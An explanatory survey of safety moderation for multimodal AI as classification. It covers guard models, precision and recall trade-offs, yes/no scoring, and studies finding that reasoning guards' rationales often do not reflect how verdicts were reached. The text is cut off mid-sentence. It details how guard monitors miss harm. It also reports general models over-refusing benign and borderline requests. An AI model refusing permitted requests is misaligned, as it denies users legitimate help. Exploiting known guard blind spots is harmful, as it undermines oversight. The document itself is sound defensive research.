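# Safety moderation of generative multimodal models as a classification task

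## What it means to treat a safety judgement as classification

Generative multimodal models are AI systems that take in or produce more than one kind of material (text, images, audio or video). The companies that run them want to block certain output, such as instructions for building a bomb or a fake nude of a real person. A common method is to treat each judgement of harm as a classification. A program assigns each piece of content to one of a few classes, usually "safe" and "unsafe", and names the kind of harm if the content is unsafe. A model that classifies the inputs or outputs of another model is called a guard model. It applies a policy, which is the written rules on what a service allows. Most policies come with a taxonomy, a list of harm categories (violence, sexual content, self-harm and so on) with their definitions.

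Two kinds of system need this treatment. A vision-language model takes images and text and writes text. For example, a user might photograph a mushroom and ask whether it is edible. An image or video generator takes a description and returns a picture or a clip. A vision-language model can do harm only through the text it writes, though an image may be what makes that text dangerous. A generator's output can be harmful simply because of what it depicts. Some newer models, called unified models, do both. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases) for these models, includes malicious editing, where the user supplies a harmless photograph and an instruction that would make it harmful. Omni-modal models take text, images, audio and video in any combination.

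### Where the harm lies

A photograph of a kitchen knife on a chopping board is unobjectionable with the caption "Sharpened and ready for Sunday lunch", but it reads as a threat with the caption "Waiting for her to get home". The second caption mentions no violence and would be harmless under a picture of a dog. This is cross-modal harm, which arises from a combination of inputs that are each harmless alone. *Unveiling Covert Toxicity in Multimodal Data via Toxicity Association Graphs* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same object in its instructions for a first-pass check of image-text pairs. Under those instructions, a knife in a kitchen counts as a cooking tool unless the text explicitly gives it a harmful intent. The second caption is a close call under that rule because its threat is only implied, so the judgement depends heavily on how the policy is worded.

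The harm can also be in the image, the request or the response alone. A photograph of a stabbing victim may break the rules without any accompanying text. If a user uploads a photo of a knife and asks where to aim it at someone, the request is harmful regardless of the image. If the user asks only how to hold the knife and the model replies with advice on wounding people, the harm is in the response.

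In *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), annotators rated each image, each text and each image-text pair as safe, borderline or unsafe, which gives 27 possible patterns. Only 17 occurred, because some are impossible. For instance, a clearly unsafe text never makes a safe pair. But a safe image and a safe text sometimes form an unsafe pair, as when a rooftop view comes with the user's remark that they have always wondered what falling feels like.

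### The task stated formally

The thing that a guard model classifies is its judgement target. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, distinguish three. Let I be the image, q the user's request and a the model's answer. The guard then receives

- I, when the target is the image;
- (I, q), when the target is the request;
- (I, q, a), when the target is the response.

The request comes with its image because nobody can judge the question "how do I buy this" without seeing what "this" is. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024), which gives this example, notes that the question may still be ambiguous if the image shows several objects, and recommends classifying the response instead in such cases.

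The user's message and the assistant's reply can receive different verdicts. In an example from *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, so a harmless question gets a harmful answer. The reverse is just as common, as when an assistant politely refuses a harmful request. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) labels such a refusal as fit to deliver.

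Now write x for whatever the guard receives, and P for the policy, a set of rules r₁, …, rₙ. The task is a function

f(x, P) = (y, c),

where y is either safe or unsafe, and c is the harm category when y is unsafe. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a family of guard models from Ant Group, states the task in this form and adds an optional written justification. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, let c contain several categories at once. The definition of Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, also covers image generators, in which case the response is a picture. At its barest the whole apparatus fits in a prompt: one test in *Yuvion VL* (2026) shows a model an image and tells it to reply with exactly one word, safe or unsafe.

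The label "safe" here means only that x breaks no rule in P. If P has no rule about threats, the correct verdict on the knife and its second caption is "safe". *SingGuard* acknowledges that risks the active policy does not cover may still get that label.

The classifier usually computes a score for how likely x is to be unsafe, and the operator picks a threshold above which x counts as unsafe. When a classifier scores each harm category separately, Inan and colleagues take the highest score as the overall score. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful content but also flags more innocent content.

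A safety verdict does not determine what happens next. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of text chat, treats where to check (the request, the response or both) and what to do after a flag (block or rewrite) as decisions separate from classification.

### Counting the errors

Every verdict is either right or wrong against a reference label, so a table of four counts describes a classifier's record. Suppose a guard model checks 1,000 items, of which 100 are unsafe.

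| | Flagged as unsafe | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Four measures follow:

- Recall is the share of truly unsafe items that the classifier flags: 80/100 = 0.80.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly unsafe: 80/125 = 0.64.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe items that the classifier wrongly flags: 45/900 = 0.05.
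- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71.

Precision and F1 depend on the proportion of unsafe content in the data. Suppose the same classifier runs on a service where 100 of every 10,000 items are unsafe. With recall still at 0.80 and the false positive rate still at 0.05, it catches 80 unsafe items and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Precision drops to 0.14 and F1 to 0.24. A good F1 on a test set with a high proportion of harmful material therefore predicts little about the number of wrongful blocks in ordinary use.

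F1 can also make very different classifiers look alike. Chi and colleagues compared their guard with GPT-4o mini, a general model told to act as a classifier, on requests that came with images. The F1 scores were fairly close, at 0.733 and 0.643. But the guard caught 62.3% of the unsafe requests and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the safe ones, while GPT-4o mini caught 94.3% and wrongly flagged 68.1%. Part of that 68.1% is an artefact, because Chi and colleagues counted it as an "unsafe" verdict whenever the general model declined to classify. Both models are now old, but F1 still has this limitation.

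Test sets with no safe items hide this kind of failure. The requests in MM-SafetyBench, a widely used benchmark, are all unsafe, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey of datasets, so a program that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Palaskar and colleagues found that GLM-4.1V, an open vision-language model, reached an F1 of 97.8% on MM-SafetyBench. On their own benchmark, where only a third of the pairs are unsafe, its F1 was 51.9% and its accuracy was 40.8%, which together imply that it flagged about 97% of the unsafe pairs and 87% of the others.

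### Alternatives to classification

The main alternative to a guard model, which leaves the generator's parameters unchanged, is to train the generator itself to decline harmful requests or answer only the harmless part of them. This needs no second model at run time and is already partly effective: Hu and colleagues attribute part of their results to the chat model handling many harmful requests safely without any filter. But Zhu and colleagues argue that safety training takes extra time and computing power, can weaken a model's reasoning, leaves the model open to easy jailbreaks (prompts that get round its training), and requires expensive retraining for each new fault.

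When a model itself refuses requests, there is no threshold to set, but there is still a trade-off between missed harm and false alarms. Palaskar and colleagues changed the instructions given to Gemini 1.5, an older Google model. This cut its refusal rate from 62.4% to 10.4% on borderline requests, which it should have answered, but also from 90.8% to 53.9% on unsafe requests.

The two approaches also overlap. In *SafeGRPO* (2025), a safety training method, the generator itself does the classification. It has to tag the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe before it answers, and must refuse if the combination is unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes using both approaches together for defence in depth, with classifiers around models that are trained to respond safely.

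Another option is to rank responses. Annotators, human or machine, see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and training then pushes the model towards the preferred kind of answer. SPA-VL, a dataset of this type, has 100,788 preference pairs, and *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) is a recent example. A ranking can show that one of two acceptable answers is more careful, which a safe/unsafe label cannot. But it sets no threshold for acceptability, so the better of two answers may still be one that no service should show. A system that must decide within a second whether to release a response needs that threshold. Wang and colleagues list one dataset, BeaverTails-V, with 30,414 items, as having both preferences and absolute labels.

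Human reviewers did better than models on hard cases when Palaskar and colleagues compared them. Individual annotators scored an F1 of 91% on their benchmark, against 74.6% for the best of seventeen models, all from 2025 or earlier. The human score is somewhat inflated because each annotator's grade counted towards the majority vote used as the correct answer. Reviewers also disagree with each other. When He and colleagues had pairs of annotators choose among four actions (allow, warn, review, refuse), the two gave the same answer on 85.51% of 27,819 items. The decisive limit on human review is volume, since no staff can read every message before it goes out. In practice, human judgement enters mostly through the labels used to train classifiers and the review of doubtful cases.

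### A short history

The first automatic image filters each looked for one thing. NudeNet (2019) detected nudity, and Q16 (2022) sorted images into appropriate and inappropriate. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) criticized such rigid classifiers for ignoring context. A nudity filter cannot tell a medical illustration from pornography unless someone has built in that distinction. Commercial text moderation services were built for comments and posts. Inan and colleagues found them ill suited to chatbots, mainly because they enforced one fixed policy and did not distinguish user prompts from model responses.

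Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, set the pattern for most of what came after. It was a text-only language model fine-tuned on about three quarters of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, with the rest used for testing. The six harm categories in its taxonomy served directly as the classifier's classes, and it had separate instructions for requests and for responses.

Image guards followed in 2024. LlavaGuard judged single images and returned a rating, one of nine categories and a short rationale. Llama Guard 3 Vision, released that November, classified conversations about an image under thirteen categories. Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), like LlavaGuard, judged single images. It was trained to detect sexual, dangerous and violent content, and did not cover conversations or harm from text printed on an image. All of these are now baselines for newer systems.

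Since late 2025, guards have been built for a wider range of inputs. Zhu and colleagues built one for text, images, video and audio in December 2025, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) introduced another in February. On benchmarks of requests with images, GuardReasoner-Omni averaged 92.42%, against 76.13% for GuardReasoner-VL, which handles only images and text, so covering more types of input did not make it worse at the older task. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for omni-modal guards, followed in October. Coverage is still incomplete, however. When *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tested guards on requests to systems that generate video with sound, several could process only part of the input, and image-and-text guards had to judge requests containing video from the text alone.

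Safety classifiers also differ in how they get the policy. OpenAI explains that a traditional classifier isn't given the rules but infers them from thousands of examples labelled according to them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 for text, takes the policy as input for each judgement, so an operator can change the rules without retraining. Llama Guard had already taken category descriptions as part of its input, but later guards rely much more on written policies. SingGuard does so for images as well as text, and *Shieldstral* (2026) poses each judgement as a yes/no question about whether the content breaks one stated rule. However, OpenAI reports that traditional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

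### Two claims for the framing

Supporters of discrete labels make two claims for them, the first being that they make safety easier to measure. Helff and colleagues consider output that a program can parse essential for evaluating images at scale, and the four measures above can be calculated only because verdicts can be counted. But Inan and colleagues noted early on that classifiers trained on different taxonomies are hard to compare, since one may have a class for illegal weapons and another may not. Hu and colleagues add that a classifier's accuracy in isolation does not show how much harmful content users see or how often the system refuses them unnecessarily. Discrete labels make safety easier to measure to the extent that different people would assign the same labels and that better scores go with less harm in use.

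The second claim is that labels make models easier to steer, because a verdict can trigger an action. OpenAI reports that its internal classifier checks the output of its image generator and of Sora 2, a video generator, step by step and blocks unsafe material during generation. A case from He and colleagues is harder to handle this way. A user sends a photograph of flames and smoke and asks where the elevator is. Directions to the elevator could get the user killed, and a refusal would leave them in a burning building. The model should warn the user and direct them to the stairs, but a label of "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't specify that response.

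## How a generative model is made to return a verdict

A vision-language model produces text, so anyone using one as a guard model has to choose where in its computation to read off a verdict. First, a vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, called visual tokens, which join the vectors for the words of the input. The language model passes all these vectors through many layers, then gives a number called a logit to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

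Developers get a verdict from a generative model in four main ways. They attach a small classifier to the model's internal vectors, train the model to write a label, compare the logits of "yes" and "no", or have the model write out its reasoning along with the label. These methods differ in how much they cost to run, whether the operator can adjust a threshold, and whether the verdict comes with an explanation. *Granite Vision* (2025), which describes a small IBM model, justifies recasting safety tasks as classification on the grounds that it encourages models to discriminate well and provides "a clear, quantifiable metric".

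### A classifier attached to the model

In *HoliSafe*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) attach a small network called the Visual Guard Module to a vision-language model that still answers users. The resulting models include SafeLLaVA and SafeQwen2.5-VL, named after the open models they are built on. The system takes an image and a question as usual. After the language model's last layer, it condenses the visual tokens into a single vector and passes it to the module, which has two linear layers with a non-linear function between them. The module returns a probability for each class, while the language model writes its reply. In one example, the image shows a theft, the module returns "property crimes" with a probability of 91.9%, and the model refuses the request.

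ETRI, the South Korean institute behind the work, counts 20 categories. The published taxonomy has 18 subcategories, such as terrorism and medical advice, and a sexual content category with no subcategories. A class for safe images would bring the total to 20.

During training, the module learns to predict the image's label while the language model learns to write suitable replies. The training set has 10,215 image-question-answer examples, and the supplement to the conference version, *HoliSafe* (2026), adds about as many ordinary conversations without refusals. As with other safety training, there is no second model to run, but the operator has to fine-tune the generator.

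The module's label covers only the image. When a rooftop view is paired with a remark about falling, the correct label is still "safe", so any caution has to come from the language model's reply. Lee and colleagues include such pairs in the training data for that reason.

A separate guard model can use an attached classifier too. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, built one called ResponseGuard, whose judgement target is the response. It takes the request, the response and any image, and runs them once through a model with 2 billion parameters. The vector at the last token then stands for the whole input. ResponseGuard measures how similar this vector is to two learned reference vectors for safe content and four for harmful content. It combines the similarities into one score per group, z_safe and z_harm, and returns

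p = 1 / (1 + exp(z_safe − z_harm)),

the probability that the response is harmful. The model writes nothing.

### A written label

Another option is to keep the model generating text but train it to write only a short verdict. Chi and colleagues give Llama Guard 3 Vision a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation with its image, and the required output format. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the content is unsafe, lists the codes of the violated categories on a new line. If an assistant explains how to make nerve gas, the right code is S9, for indiscriminate weapons.

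The fine-tuning data comprised 22,500 examples for judging requests and 40,034 for judging responses. During training, Chi and colleagues dropped random categories that the example did not violate, shuffled the numbering, and changed the expected answers to match. A model that had memorized "nerve gas means S9" would then often be wrong, so it had to use the list it was given. On Meta's internal test set, the finished guard caught 91.6% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 1.6% of safe ones, far better than its results on requests.

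Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter successor from 2025, also takes text and images and returns a label. Neither model was built for video. *GuardReasoner-Omni* tested Llama Guard 4 on video by having it classify 16 frames from each clip and flagging the clip if any frame was flagged. This procedure misses any harm that depends on the order of events, such as a step-by-step demonstration of assembling a weapon.

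Given a policy and an image, LlavaGuard writes a rating, a category and a rationale, in that order. It names a category even for safe images, using "not applicable" for those that raise no safety concern. Because the model generates text from left to right, the rationale cannot influence the rating that comes before it. Training on rationales may still have improved the ratings, and Helff and colleagues argue that it teaches the model the right reasons. The smaller of the two LlavaGuard models takes 0.075 seconds per image.

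A written label alone gives the operator nothing to adjust, because the word "unsafe" looks the same whether its probability was 51% or 99%.

### A score from "yes" and "no"

Google's ShieldGemma 2 recovers that probability. The input is an image, the text of one policy and the question of whether the image violates it, with an instruction to start the answer with "Yes" or "No". Instead of waiting for an answer, the system takes the log-likelihoods of the two words, LL(Yes) and LL(No), and computes

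p = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α).

With T = 1 and α = 0, this is the probability of "Yes" divided by the sum of the two probabilities. Raising T or α moves the result towards 0.5 and lowers the classifier's confidence.

Each request covers one policy, so checking an image for sexual, dangerous and violent content takes three requests. *ShieldGemma 2* recommends storing the computation for the parts that stay the same across requests, chiefly the image. It also reports that taking the likelier word, without tuning the threshold, lowers F1 by only 0.8%. The score is therefore mainly useful for letting each operator choose its own balance between missed harm and false alarms. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure of setting the threshold on validation data to meet a target for precision,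 recall or cost.

The score measures the model's confidence, not how severe the content is. A mild insult can score 0.99 when the model is asked whether the content is an insult. Measuring severity requires separate labels, such as the five-level ordering that Wang and colleagues use in SafeAtlas-VL.

### Shieldstral

Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released on 4 August 2026, takes the yes/no design furthest. According to Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026), the model has 3.8 billion parameters and accepts about 32,000 tokens of input. It runs on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory, and anyone can download it, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026).

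After a fixed opening message, each input has three fields. The instruction gives the context and how strict to be. The query is one yes/no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?". The document is the content to judge: a request, a response, both together, or an image with or without text. Shieldstral processes all this in a single pass and computes

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

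where z_yes and z_no are the logits of the two words. Suppose that z_yes = 1.2 and z_no = 0.4. Then exp(1.2) = 3.32 and exp(0.4) = 1.49, so s = 3.32/4.81 = 0.69. A service with a threshold of 0.5 flags the item, and a service with a threshold of 0.7 lets it through. Only the gap between the logits matters. Here it is 0.8, and reaching a score of 0.7 would take a gap of about 0.85.

The yes/no format also lets developers combine public safety datasets for training, even when they use different taxonomies and kinds of label. For example, a dataset with a "hate" label and one with a plain "harmful" label can both supply answers to yes/no questions. Mistral's team converted 45.2 million text samples from public sources in this way. They added 4.4 million texts written by a language model and 4.5 million samples with images, for a total of 54.1 million. They varied the wording of instructions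 and queries, and matched the stated strictness to the source, using strict for jailbreak attempts and lenient for data on response quality.

For data that combines images and text, the team wrote one query about the image, one about the text and one about both. The answer to the combined query is "unsafe" if either part is unsafe and "safe" otherwise, so these samples cannot teach the model to recognize harm that arises only when an image and text are combined.

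#### Contrastive pairs

A model trained only to spot harmful content might learn to answer "yes" whenever something looks bad, whatever the question. To prevent this, Mistral's team paired the same content with questions that have different answers, so the model has to use the question to get both right. In one example, the text encourages someone to wait until people are asleep and then set the place on fire. The model should answer "yes" when asked whether the text encourages or glorifies physical violence, and "no" when asked about a related category that the text does not fall under.

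The team made some of these pairs from existing datasets by asking about categories missing from an item's labels. For others, a language model rewrote a harmless text to fit one category but not its neighbour, and wrote a question about each. This method cannot produce unsafe photographs, so for images the team varied the questions instead, using about 2,000 phrasings. Roughly 30% of these are reversed, as in "Is this image safe from violence?", so a high score means the image is fine.

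#### Results on unfamiliar categories

To find out whether the model had learned to apply questions rather than memorized categories, the team wrote a second taxonomy with 52 narrow categories. Ten of its twelve broad headings have a loose counterpart in the training taxonomy, but none of the narrow categories matches one exactly. Each question comes with texts that fit it and texts that fit only a neighbouring category, such as kidnapping for a question about physical violence. *Shieldstral* reports these results on a validation set, in per cent:

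| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no safety training | 37.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on public data | 62.7 | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 |
| Trained on public and generated data | 77.6 | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 |
| Merged model | 86.1 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 |

The F1 column alone is misleading. The base model never output "yes" and was right 37.8% of the time, so about 62% of the items must be violations, and a program that always output "yes" would have an F1 of about 77. Adding generated data raised F1 to 84.4, but the precision and recall imply that the model still output "yes" for about half of the items whose correct answer was "no". The merged model did so for only about one in eight. It blends the parameters of three models, with 60% from the one trained on all the data, 30% from the one trained on public data and 10% from a general instruction-following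 model. The same language models produced this validation set and the generated training data, which may inflate the scores of the versions trained on that data.

The separate test set avoids this problem by using different language models. Shieldstral scored 91.3 on it, against 94.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, a larger OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The gap varied widely by category. The larger model led 94.3 to 83.0 on kidnapping, but Shieldstral led 93.9 to 65.0 on the broader category of attacks on groups. Since gpt-oss-safeguard is nearly seven times as large and had a detailed policy for each category, its overall lead may not come from reasoning. Shieldstral is also weaker in some languages, scoring 55.5 on Indonesian requests against 78.5 for gpt-oss-safeguard. The test contains only text, so it does not show how well Shieldstral applies unfamiliar questions to images.

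### Reasoning before the verdict

The omni-modal guards OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni write an explanation as well as a label. OmniGuard returns a safety label, the violated categories and a critique that justifies the judgement. Zhu and colleagues describe the critique as an intermediate step in the decision, but they list it last, and a critique written after the label could not influence it. GuardReasoner-Omni, by contrast, takes the user's request and the assistant's response, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a verdict on each.

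OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni both learn to explain from larger models. Zhu and colleagues gave a large model each item with its correct label and categories, and asked it to explain why the label was right. OmniGuard then learned to reproduce the label, the categories and the explanation. The GuardReasoner-Omni team also supplied the correct labels, and had a language model check and revise the explanations over three rounds. Supplying the labels keeps wrong verdicts out of the training data, but it also means the guards learn from explanations written to justify a known answer rather than from reasoning used to reach it.

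GuardReasoner-Omni is then trained with reinforcement learning. The model tries each item several times, and training favours the attempts with the highest reward. This stage uses only items on which earlier attempts were partly right and partly wrong. An attempt scores half a point for a correct verdict on the request and half a point for a correct verdict on the response, but nothing if the format is wrong. If both verdicts are correct, a long answer loses part of the reward.

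That length penalty cut the average output by more than a third, from about 280 tokens to 177. F1 on requests stayed the same or rose slightly. On responses, it rose from 71.43 to 72.77 for the smaller model and fell from 73.05 to 72.85 for the larger.

### Accuracy and delay

A model that reasons first must generate all of its reasoning before the verdict, and each token takes another step of computation. Na compared ResponseGuard with GuardReasoner-VL, which reasons first, on the same benchmarks. Both were trained on the same collection of examples, but ResponseGuard used only the labels.

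| | ResponseGuard (2B, label only) | GuardReasoner-VL (3B, reasons first) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on responses | 77.31 | 76.56 |
| F1 on requests | 75.91 | 78.71 |
| F1 on text-only requests | 77.76 | 78.74 |
| F1 on harmful images | 65.52 | 70.93 |
| Tokens written per verdict | 0 | about 238 |
| Time per verdict | 67.6 milliseconds | 10.12 seconds |

The two guards differ in speed by a factor of about 150 on text. An image adds 88 milliseconds, and if that applies to both guards, the factor for images is closer to 65. The label-only guard is slightly more accurate on responses and clearly less accurate on images. Na suspects the trouble with images comes from the vision encoder, which training left unchanged in both guards, but a shared weakness does not explain why one guard does better. The guards also use different underlying models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

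In an earlier text-only experiment, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter model twice on the same data, once to write reasoning and a verdict and once to write only the verdict. Over three runs each, the average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. On a smaller model of a different type, reasoning lowered F1 from 80.02 to 72.97. Na concludes that either reasoning is unnecessary for moderation or current benchmarks are too easy to show its benefit. But the models were small, and a larger one might make better use of its reasoning. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) also finds no consistent advantage for reasoning guards over others. Reasoning is most likely to help with an unfamiliar or complicated policy, where gpt-oss-safeguard did better than Shieldstral, or with a request whose intent is unclear.

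Written reasoning can also make the score less useful. In Na's multimodal comparison, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were practically 0 or 1, because after a paragraph arguing that a response is harmful, the word "harmful" is almost certain to follow. This leaves the operator little room to adjust the threshold. When Na allowed false alarms on only 1% of safe items, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. ResponseGuard's scores were more spread out, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average. Excluding the half of cases it was least confident about reduced its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%.

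Speed matters most when a guard checks a response as the generator writes it, which a guard that takes ten seconds per verdict could not do. ResponseGuard can run again after every sentence, and in Na's test it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they were complete. At the same threshold it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones, which few services would accept.

Some developers try to have the model reason without writing its reasoning out. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) presents CoLaGuard, which carries out the intermediate steps in its internal vectors and so leaves no written reasoning to read. It runs 12.9 times faster than a guard that writes its reasoning out and uses 22.4 times fewer tokens, with no loss of accuracy.

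### What a written rationale adds

A rationale can help a human reviewer even if it does not improve accuracy. A moderator can check "the man on the left is holding a knife to the woman's throat" against the picture, while "unsafe, violence" gives them little detail to check. A rationale can also show which rule the guard applied, which helps when a user appeals or the policy is badly worded. For these uses, the rationale must be true. To diagnose a faulty guard, a developer also needs it to reflect what produced the verdict.

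Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, tested whether rationales are true. They had vision-language models judge image-text items from four datasets, mostly memes, and give reasons. A language model split each rationale into single visual claims, and a verifier checked each one against the image. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, simply reasoned and then answered, 19% to 27% of its claims had no support in the image, depending on the dataset.

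Improving a model's verdicts did not necessarily make its rationales more accurate. DeepEyes, a method that lets a model zoom in on parts of an image, raised accuracy on a dataset of misogynistic memes from 69.3% to 82.8%, but the share of supported claims fell from 80.6% to 74.1%. Even when every visual claim was correct, models often read a harmful meaning into a harmless item. Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to make better-supported claims by rewarding image inspection only when it made the rationale more accurate. The share of supported claims rose by about 20% over strong baselines, with similar verdict accuracy.

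It is harder to establish whether a rationale reflects the decision. Na had GuardReasoner-VL generate its reasoning several times for the same item. The verdict changed in 2.5% of cases for text and 7.8% for images, and longer reasoning was no more likely to be right. Na takes this as a sign that the guard reaches its verdict first and then generates a justification. But the verdict might also stay the same if the guard relied on its reasoning and produced the same argument each time. A better test would replace the reasoning with an argument for the opposite conclusion and check whether the verdict changed.

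Na's text-only study has more direct evidence. It trained a simple classifier to read the verdict from the model's internal state at the end of the reasoning, then applied it to earlier states. The classifier read the same verdict near the beginning, with almost the same confidence. For that model, at least, the reasoning seems to have restated a decision already made.

Few developers of guard models have examined whether a guard's explanations are faithful to how it reaches its decisions. *ConsisGuard* (2026) notes that most work on reasoning guards scores only the final decision, and argues that the rationale should apply the policy correctly and the decision should follow from it. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* notes that existing reasoning guards generally come without analysis of whether their explanations are faithful.

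*RealGuard* (2026) separates the verdict from the explanation. Its guard reasons in internal vectors and returns a label, and a separately trained component writes an explanation only when someone reviewing a case asks for one, which keeps routine checks fast. Its developers had people assess 386 of these explanations, but they caution that an explanation can help a reviewer without accurately reflecting how the guard reached its decision, and that a fluent explanation can make a wrong verdict more convincing.

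## How labels are made, and what two classes leave out

Guard models learn from labelled examples, so faults in the labels lead to faults in the models' verdicts. A label depends on the taxonomy and on the annotator, human or machine, who applies it. Developers use different taxonomies, and annotators who share a taxonomy still label some items differently.

### Drawing up a taxonomy

The closest thing to a standard list comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. According to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), the consortium's working group wrote a first version over ten weeks. Members interviewed 12 experts from civil society and reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies, along with datasets, research papers and the community guidelines of industry moderation teams. They refined the definitions by writing and reviewing test prompts.

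*AILuminate* (2025) lists 12 hazards for version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark. Four are kinds of crime: violent, nonviolent and sex-related offences, and the sexual exploitation of children. The other eight are hate, defamation, sexual content, self-harm and suicide, breaches of privacy, misuse of intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, and specialized advice on subjects such as health or law. The benchmark leaves multimodal AI to later versions, but Meta uses much the same list for guards that judge images. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives 14 categories for Llama Guard 3, including elections, which AILuminate counts under specialized advice, and abuse of code interpreters. NVIDIA's documentation page *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* describes the categories of Llama Guard 4 as based on the MLCommons taxonomy.

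Helff and colleagues based LlavaGuard's image taxonomy on text taxonomies and recent AI regulation, and added classes that matter more for pictures, such as nudity and disasters. The nine categories are hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons or substance abuse, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters or emergencies. Each has a list of what an image should not contain and what it can contain. For example, a picture can show a weapon in legal and safe use, but not an illegal weapon with the intent to promote violence.

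Wang and colleagues built the SafeAtlas-VL taxonomy mostly by merging earlier ones. They started with the taxonomy of the SPA-VL dataset, which already combined academic lists with the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic. They then added visual risks from LlavaGuard and other sources, for a total of 15 categories and 55 subcategories.

The subcategories serve mainly as search terms. Two language models expanded them into more than 8,480 short texts, such as "An image of pirated books or e-books". CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, compared these texts with a pool of 238 million images, after the team had removed duplicates and poor-quality pictures. An image stayed in the pool if its best match scored above 0.3, and that match determined its subcategory. Some of the texts describe nothing harmful. One under "trade affairs" describes a photo of a trade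 negotiation, and the sample keywords for "lending" all concern PayPal. A match therefore shows only that an image is relevant to a topic, and a separate step determines whether the image is safe.

### One photograph under three taxonomies

Under LlavaGuard's default policy, a photograph of a nude adult model posing for a drawing class is unsafe if the genitals are visible. Its category is nudity, which is separate from sexual content. The policy is less clear about a medical photograph, because it allows educational content about the human body but prohibits visible genitals.

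Llama Guard's list has categories for sexual content, sex crimes and child exploitation, but not for nudity. The drawing class counts as unsafe only if "sexual content" includes non-erotic nudity. The name alone doesn't make that clear, though an operator can supply a longer description of the category.

SafeAtlas-VL has no class for nudity or sexual content. The search text "An image of explicit nudity" belongs to the subcategory "sexism", which is part of the category "unfair". A nude image that best matches this text therefore enters the dataset under "unfair". Sexism is the largest subcategory of "unfair", with 21,011 requests compared with 7,283 for racial discrimination, and nude images may account for some of the difference. SafeAtlas-VL also has no class for self-harm, which LlavaGuard and MLCommons both list.

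Depending on the taxonomy, the same photograph can be labelled nudity, sexual content, unfairness or safe, so scores for "sexual content" under different taxonomies may not cover the same images.

*SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, reports that the field still lacks full consensus on categories and that many organizations keep their own definitions, despite growing use of the MLCommons taxonomy. Developers who adopt that taxonomy also modify it. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges the 12 hazards into seven categories so that each has enough training examples, then expands them again for benchmarking. It calls this conversion "lossy but consistent". A verdict in a merged category no longer shows which of its hazards the classifier found.

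### Harms that fit no category

Any list of hazard categories leaves something out, so Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) let annotators describe what theirs missed in *AEGIS2.0*, a dataset of 34,248 text samples. When a harmful conversation fitted none of the 12 core categories, an annotator could choose "Other" and describe the hazard in a few words. The team later sorted these descriptions into nine further categories, including malware, fraud and unauthorized advice. Adding these categories to the guard model's instructions made its safe/unsafe verdicts more accurate.

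Yu and colleagues trained ProGuard, a guard model from December 2025, on about 87,000 samples divided almost evenly between text, images, and text with images. Its taxonomy has 11 categories and 28 subcategories. Three open models assigned each unsafe sample to a subcategory, and the team kept a label if at least two of them agreed, which happened for about 93% of samples. In a check of 300 samples, people agreed with more than 90% of the labels.

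Each training sample comes with its own copy of the taxonomy, from which the team has removed random categories. If the correct category is among those removed, the guard should report that no listed category fits and propose a name of about four words.

Training rewards the two steps separately. An attempt earns half a point for judging correctly whether the harm is on the list. If the harm is listed, choosing the right category earns another half point. If it isn't, the proposed name earns up to half a point according to how close it is in meaning to a set of synonyms for the missing category. Where s is the similarity to the closest synonym, the name earns

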